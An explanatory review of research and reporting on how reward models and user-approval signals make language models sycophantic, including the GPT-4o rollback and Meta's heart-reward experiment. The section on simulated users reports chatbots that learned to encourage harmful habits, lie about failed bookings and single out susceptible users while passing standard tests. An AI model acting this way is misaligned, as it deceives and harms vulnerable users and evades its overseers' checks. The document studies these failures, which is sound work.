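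The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail too. Raters may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and giving each answer a single score can't reproduce that cycle. The researchers prove that a lean towards agreement still produces a higher average reward if the lean is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose raters never split more unevenly than 90 to 10 on any comparison, and the reward model misjudges their probabilities by one percentage point on average. The lean then has to exceed about 0.11, so a lean of 0.20 is enough. If the average error is two points, the threshold rises to 0.22 and the proof no longer covers a lean of 0.20.

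### Measuring the reward gap

To test whether actual reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a set that Sharma and colleagues had assembled to test for sycophancy. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer, and about the same for all three reward models.

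On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the corrections scored higher, so optimization should make a model more truthful there. The overall effect of training depends on how large the score gaps are and how often the model agreed before training, which a count of prompts doesn't measure.

The two sets of answers may also have differed in ways other than agreement. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap may be a reward for tone. A few of the prompts also don't fit the definition well. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief.

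They then tested whether the gap predicts what happens under training pressure, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, but raising N has a similar effect to increasing training pressure. With N = 16, an answer that scores higher than 99% of the model's output becomes about 14 times as likely to appear, while one with a middling score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

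Suppose a model agrees with the user 30% of the time, and training selects the highest-scoring of four drafts. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, one agreeing draft is enough to win, so the chance of selecting an agreeing answer rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If every correction outscores every agreeing answer, an agreeing answer wins only when all four drafts agree with the user, which happens less than 1% of the time.

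The researchers divided the prompts into those where agreement had the higher average reward and those where correction did. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the first set and less sycophantic on the second. Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But it sorted the prompts using answers that a different model had been instructed to write, so the test shows that the gap in reward carries over to answers a model gives without such instructions.

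In another comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. Both versions were existing open-source models, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

### Agreement in stronger reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer reward models still have this problem. They used five public models, including the leader on a standard ranking of reward models. They added a suggested answer to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and recorded how often each model favoured the suggestion. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it had scored the correct answer highest without any suggestion, so uncertainty about the answer can't explain a preference for a wrong suggestion.

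| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favored agreement with wrong suggestions about as often as with correct ones, so adding any suggestion may simply have disrupted its output. The other four favored agreement with correct suggestions clearly more often, but still favored agreement with wrong ones a good deal of the time.

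How developers train a reward model seems to matter a great deal. Two of the models start from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, but one favored agreement with wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the other. Size may also help, since the larger of the two Skywork-Qwen models did much better than the smaller.

These percentages show how often the user's suggestion changed the verdict on a question the reward model could answer. They aren't comparable with the 30 to 40% above, which is the share of prompts where agreement scored higher on average. Neither study tested the private reward models that the large AI companies use.

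### Warmth as another route to agreement

Agreement grows in training when answers that agree with the user earn more reward, whatever the reason. If raters like a warm manner and the model's warm answers also happen to agree with users more, training will increase agreement even if no rater wanted it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher show in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026) that warmth and agreement are hard to separate in practice. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 AI answers from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five language models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

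The warmer models made more mistakes on questions with a known answer. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 given in the paper's abstract. The warmer models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

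To check whether retraining alone had caused the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. All the warm models except the smallest also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they seem to have become less willing to contradict people rather than less capable in general.

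The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, and GPT-4o may have softened some facts along with the tone. The models also learned by copying examples rather than from ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that people's ratings make models warm. If ratings do have that effect, the experiment suggests that a developer who rewards friendliness could end up with a more sycophantic model, even after removing every vote for a false claim from the preference data.

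### When the person who asked also rates the answer

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. Raters may think it kinder to support the user, whether or not they share the belief. Or they may hold the same belief and think the agreeing answer is correct.

If the shared belief matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Somebody who writes "I think muscle turns into fat" usually believes it, whereas an independent rater may know it is false. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that training on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on other people's ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be the clearest case, because the person who clicks is nearly always the person who asked.

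Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If the users who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters judge the answers instead, and a fifth of them share the misconception, it wins only 40% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3). The reward gap changes from +1.39 to −0.41, so training on the independent ratings would reduce agreement. But if 70% of the independent raters share the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 65% of comparisons, and training would still increase agreement.

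Testing the conjecture by comparing existing datasets requires knowing who wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters generally bring their own questions, but HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests, which leaves it unclear who actually wrote them. The preference for validating answers was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, which would count against the conjecture only if the crowdworkers were rating other people's prompts. The two datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so even a clear difference in preference would be hard to interpret.

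Community Alignment offers a better comparison because it contains both kinds of prompt. According to the codebook in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which documents the dataset, 62,295 of its conversations began with a ready-made prompt and 27,961 did not. Researchers could grade both groups to see whether annotators favour unwarranted agreement more when they write the opening prompt themselves. They would need to match the conversations by topic, since annotators may choose more personal topics than the ready-made prompts cover. They should also limit the test to the first answer, because annotators who start from a ready-made prompt may write the later messages themselves.

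A new experiment could go further by having each participant rate answers to their own messages and to a stranger's. If participants also said beforehand whether they believed the claim in each message, the researchers could compare each message's author with strangers who share the author's misconception. The two groups should give similar ratings if only the shared belief matters. If authors favour agreement more, they are probably defending something besides the belief, as the research on flattery and self-esteem would suggest.

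### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Developers who can't remove the bias from people's ratings could correct for it in training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, and leaving all other rewards alone. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from growing while changing the trained model as little as possible. Its size is

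λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among the corrections. If corrections already score higher, the penalty is zero. In the worked example it is 0.20, exactly the size of the reward gap, and the model goes on endorsing the false belief 30% of the time at any pressure.

The penalty guarantees only that preference training won't increase sycophancy, and doesn't correct the sycophancy a model already had. The models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues examined acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, so preventing an increase would have achieved little. A developer could set a larger penalty, but that might make the model contrary.

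The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, such as another language model acting as a judge. Detection is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out or by how gently it qualifies the belief. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, perhaps those that agree only by implication. With the penalty still at 0.20, these answers keep their advantage, and training selects for them. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at pressure 5 and 50% at pressure 10, compared with 54% and 76% without the penalty. But at pressure 10 the detector misses about two thirds of the agreeing answers, so developers who rely on it would underestimate how sycophantic the model is.

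Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried such a penalty. They scored answers for signs of sycophancy with a linear probe, which takes a sum of the reward model's internal activity using fixed weights. Penalizing answers with high scores reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models.

Fein and colleagues were less successful with a related method. They identified the pattern of activity associated with agreeing with the user and removed it from the reward models. This technique reduced the models' biases about answer length and expressions of uncertainty, but it couldn't reduce support for wrong suggestions without also losing some support for correct ones. The internal signal for agreement with the user seems to overlap with signals that help the models recognise a good answer.

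For this reason, the proposed penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false as well as which answers agree with them. Developers can do this for training questions with known answers, but for those questions they could also reward correct answers directly. It is uncertain whether the penalty's effect on such questions would carry over to other conversations, and Shapira and colleagues haven't yet trained a model with their penalty.

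Developers can also change the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a method that starts with pairs of answers in which neither is especially agreeable. A language model rewrites the answer that people rejected so that it validates the user more. The developers then retrain the reward model on the altered pairs, in which the more agreeable answer lost. This method needs no detector during final training, but it could also make the reward model give lower scores to warranted agreement.

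Shapira and colleagues also think their results support replacing human ratings with written rules or AI judges, which needn't share people's biases. But AI judges can have a similar bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Gemma, a Google model, choose between answers according to the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model that gives each type of behaviour its own weight, and the weight for sycophancy was still positive. When they required undesirable behaviours to have weights of zero or less, the reward became less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

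The penalty is hardest to apply to personal quarrels, where people most clearly prefer an agreeing AI but nobody can label the user's belief true or false.

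## What happened when thumbs-up data were used in training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The update's training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it is an obvious case in which to look for the growth in agreement that the mathematics predicts.

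### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns.

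The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI also added the thumbs data as a reward signal. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Each change had looked beneficial to the company on its own, but changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old rewards scored a flattering answer 0.30 points below an honest one, and that three changes each raised the flattering answer's score by 0.12. Any one change would leave the flattering answer 0.18 points behind, so training would still favour honesty, but all three would put it 0.06 points ahead, and training would start to increase flattery.

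OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

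The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery could have improved its results on all of these measures.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, including one known internally as HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during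 hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

The public reaction was very different from the test result. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The people who complained may not have been typical, since the reporters describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. Many may also have seen the flattery in other users' conversations, and onlookers tend to judge flattery more harshly than the people who receive it, as the users in the A/B test did.

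### Thumbs data or something else

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, the company would have to train the same update with and without it, then compare how often the two versions endorse mistaken claims or bad decisions. Neither post reports such a test.

The employees' account is more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams that examined what went into HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But "exchanges users liked" could cover more than thumbs feedback. OpenAI's first post also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the April update may have increased the influence of such data rather than introduced it.

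Sycophancy had also increased before April. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. The thumbs-up signal was added in April, so it can't explain flattery in GG.

Users' choices between two answers may also have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, write that an internal shift towards user feedback helped make the model sycophantic. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted by ziyunli under the same title, ChatGPT offered users a choice between two answers millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the *Journal* that GPT-4o owed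 much of its popularity to these choices. They called the method "local user preference optimization". Some staff had warned that relying on it too heavily could make the model unsafe.

If these reports are right, removing the thumbs signal would not have removed all the pressure to please, because the same users were also choosing between two answers to their own questions.

### One signal varied at Meta

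Meta has published a test much closer to the missing one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, its researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). A third reward, for answers likely to receive a heart emoji, had a weight of zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

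| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 128 per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The published margin of error for the increase is about 19% to 37%. That range is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent although one person can send many. The smaller gain of 9.7% barely passes the usual test of significance, so it could easily be due to chance.

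The new reward made the model more cheerful. It used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to end conversations. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because satisfied users often click on goodbyes, even though the goodbye itself may not have made them satisfied. When the new reward had the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

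Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed at 0.7. With the heart reward weighted at 0.3, helpfulness's share of the total weight dropped from 70% to 54%. OpenAI's primary signal may have lost influence in a similar way, without anyone deciding to lower its weight.

Meta's experiment shows that training on approval clicks changes a deployed model's manner. Meta didn't measure sycophancy, so it is unclear whether this training also makes the model agree with mistaken users, but there is some reason to suspect that it does. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because people seldom send a heart to an AI that has refused their request. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warmth tends to increase agreement, so if users give hearts to warm answers, a reward for hearts could increase both warmth and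 agreement.

### What models learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users, because deliberately training a chatbot to exploit real people would be unethical. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated their conversations with it. The researchers then trained the Llama model to produce more answers like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones, and repeated the process with new conversations. Their training method uses separate good and bad examples, which thumbs data provide, and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

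The researchers tried this in four settings and gave the simulated users reasons to reward bad behaviour:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users discussing politics liked agreement, and the chatbot learned to endorse even extreme views.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
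- Some users were undecided about a risky act, such as smoking for the first time, and enjoyed it if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested, for example, that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while treating everyone else appropriately. The susceptible users did not have to be described as gullible for this to happen, since the chatbot could learn to use other differences.

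A language model can adapt its answers to the conversation, so the ratings of the 98% do not necessarily outweigh those of the susceptible 2%, as they would if everyone got the same answer. If susceptible users write differently from others, training can make harmful answers to them more likely without changing the answers others get. A weak average preference for agreement, like those in the large preference collections, could therefore hide a strong preference among users the model can distinguish from the rest.

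A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators in general. Users reveal a good deal about themselves before rating an answer, and they often have the most at stake.

The problem was also hard to detect and fix. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the tests did not include the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead.

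The study's main weakness is that Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. It shows that training can find and exploit such preferences, but not how many real users have them or whether the other rewards a company uses in training would limit their effect. In the smoking scenario, the simulated users had a good experience after following bad advice, which the researchers call unrealistic.

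### Thumbs in real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs, or to make moral judgments or take actions that don't reflect the user's own values.

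An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings in more than 95% of test cases, but that standard is fairly easy to meet with so few levels.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk potential more often than to conversations in general, and this was true for all three kinds of risk. The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the gap, but the researchers found consistent patterns across subjects, so the gap isn't merely due to people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

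Only part of this concerns sycophancy. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs. In some of the worst cases, it agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance. The risk to users' actions came mostly from other behavior, such as writing a complete message for the user to send to a romantic partner. People may give that a thumbs-up because it saved them effort. The researchers also mention a lasting wish to defer to someone else as a possible explanation.

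The thumbs ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who bring their troubles to a chatbot may also rate more generously. The result shows that users did not, on the whole, give these conversations lower ratings, as they would be expected to if they had noticed a problem and disliked it.

The researchers then tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, for instance by asking Claude to settle a moral question for the user. For each prompt, they used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude, a method called best-of-N selection. The share of disempowering answers did not change much when the model had more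 answers to choose from.

This preference model therefore had no strong bias toward disempowering answers, despite what the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them either. The AI grader was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction. Both results can be right, because the thumbs ratings came from conversations on different topics with different people, whereas the preference model compared answers to the same prompt. Sharma, McCain and colleagues discuss what could happen if a company trained on such ratings, but they don't report training Claude on them.

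### Who clicks, on what, and when

A company that trains on user ratings gets data only from the people who choose to rate. In Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people were bonding with the AI. Someone who asks for a currency conversion and gets it usually leaves without rating the answer.

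Thumbs-up data can make agreement look better than it is if satisfied users click more often after an answer that agrees with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people receive an answer that takes their side and another 1,000 receive one that corrects them, and that 700 in each group are satisfied. Of the satisfied people, 2% click thumbs-up after the agreeing answer, because it moved them, but only 1% after the correction. In both groups, 2% of the dissatisfied people click thumbs-down. The agreeing answer gets 14 thumbs up and 6 down, or 70% approval. The correction gets 7 up and 6 down, or 54%. A reward model trained on these clicks would score agreement higher, although both answers satisfied the same number of people.

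The kinds of conversations users rate also change over time. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the period the Anthropic researchers studied, particularly from about June 2025. They suggest this may be partly because better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people click to report a failure and emotional conversations make up more of those that are rated. A company's feedback could therefore shift towards personal subjects even if people kept using the model for the same things.

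Users also give most ratings before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who asks for help with a message to a former partner can rate the draft immediately, but learns how the partner reacts only after sending it, and may never return to change the rating.

In the Claude data, approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and expressed regret in the same conversation. Some wrote that the message they had sent "wasn't me". Approval was above average when users had come to believe something false, and most still held the belief. Waiting longer before asking for a rating might therefore help with advice that visibly fails, but not with a false belief that the user never has reason to question. This comparison is rough, and approval for regretted advice was low partly because the researchers identified those cases largely by the regret users expressed.

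Measuring return visits instead of clicks doesn't solve the problem either. In Meta's data, new users whose thumbs-up rate was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in their second week, which would mean, for example, about 41% staying instead of 40%. But people also returned more often to HH, and in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the preference for an agreeing AI did not fade.

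### Shown, likely or possible

Meta's experiment shows that training on approval clicks can change a deployed model's manner. User feedback probably also increased GPT-4o's sycophancy, though this has not been shown. OpenAI, which had the training data, reached that conclusion, employees gave reporters a similar account, and theory and simulation both support the mechanism. It is unknown how much of the increase came from thumbs ratings and how much came from memory, users' choices between answers, or other changes.

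Training on thumbs data may also have amplified flattery and agreement in other deployed models, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic's preference model shows that a reward need not strongly favour the kind of answers users approve of. The simulated therapist learned to single out susceptible users, but no evidence from real users shows a company's model learning to do so. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, but a much smaller share than the susceptible 2% in the simulation.

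A company could settle the question for its own model by repeating Meta's experiment with thumbs-up data and adding a measure of unwarranted agreement. It would need to check personal conversations separately, because the change there could be large even if the average change is small.

### What developers did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", though it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data.

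GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

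In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which Schechner and colleagues say include one-click feedback. They report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from its effect on engagement.

OpenAI has also given users more control. According to Fortune (2026), when the company developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took into account that some users liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Users of these models can choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. People who dislike effusive answers can avoid them, but they can't tell from a warmth setting how readily the model will agree with them when they are wrong.

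Meta's researchers suggested rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, which should stop the model from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation. They also recommended using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide which new models to release. A company that did this would select for approval even if it never trained on clicks. The Anthropic researchers proposed basing rewards on how users fare in the long run, and having chatbots check in with people from time to time. Such a chatbot could ask the user who messaged a former partner how it went, which would give the company a rating from someone who knew the outcome.
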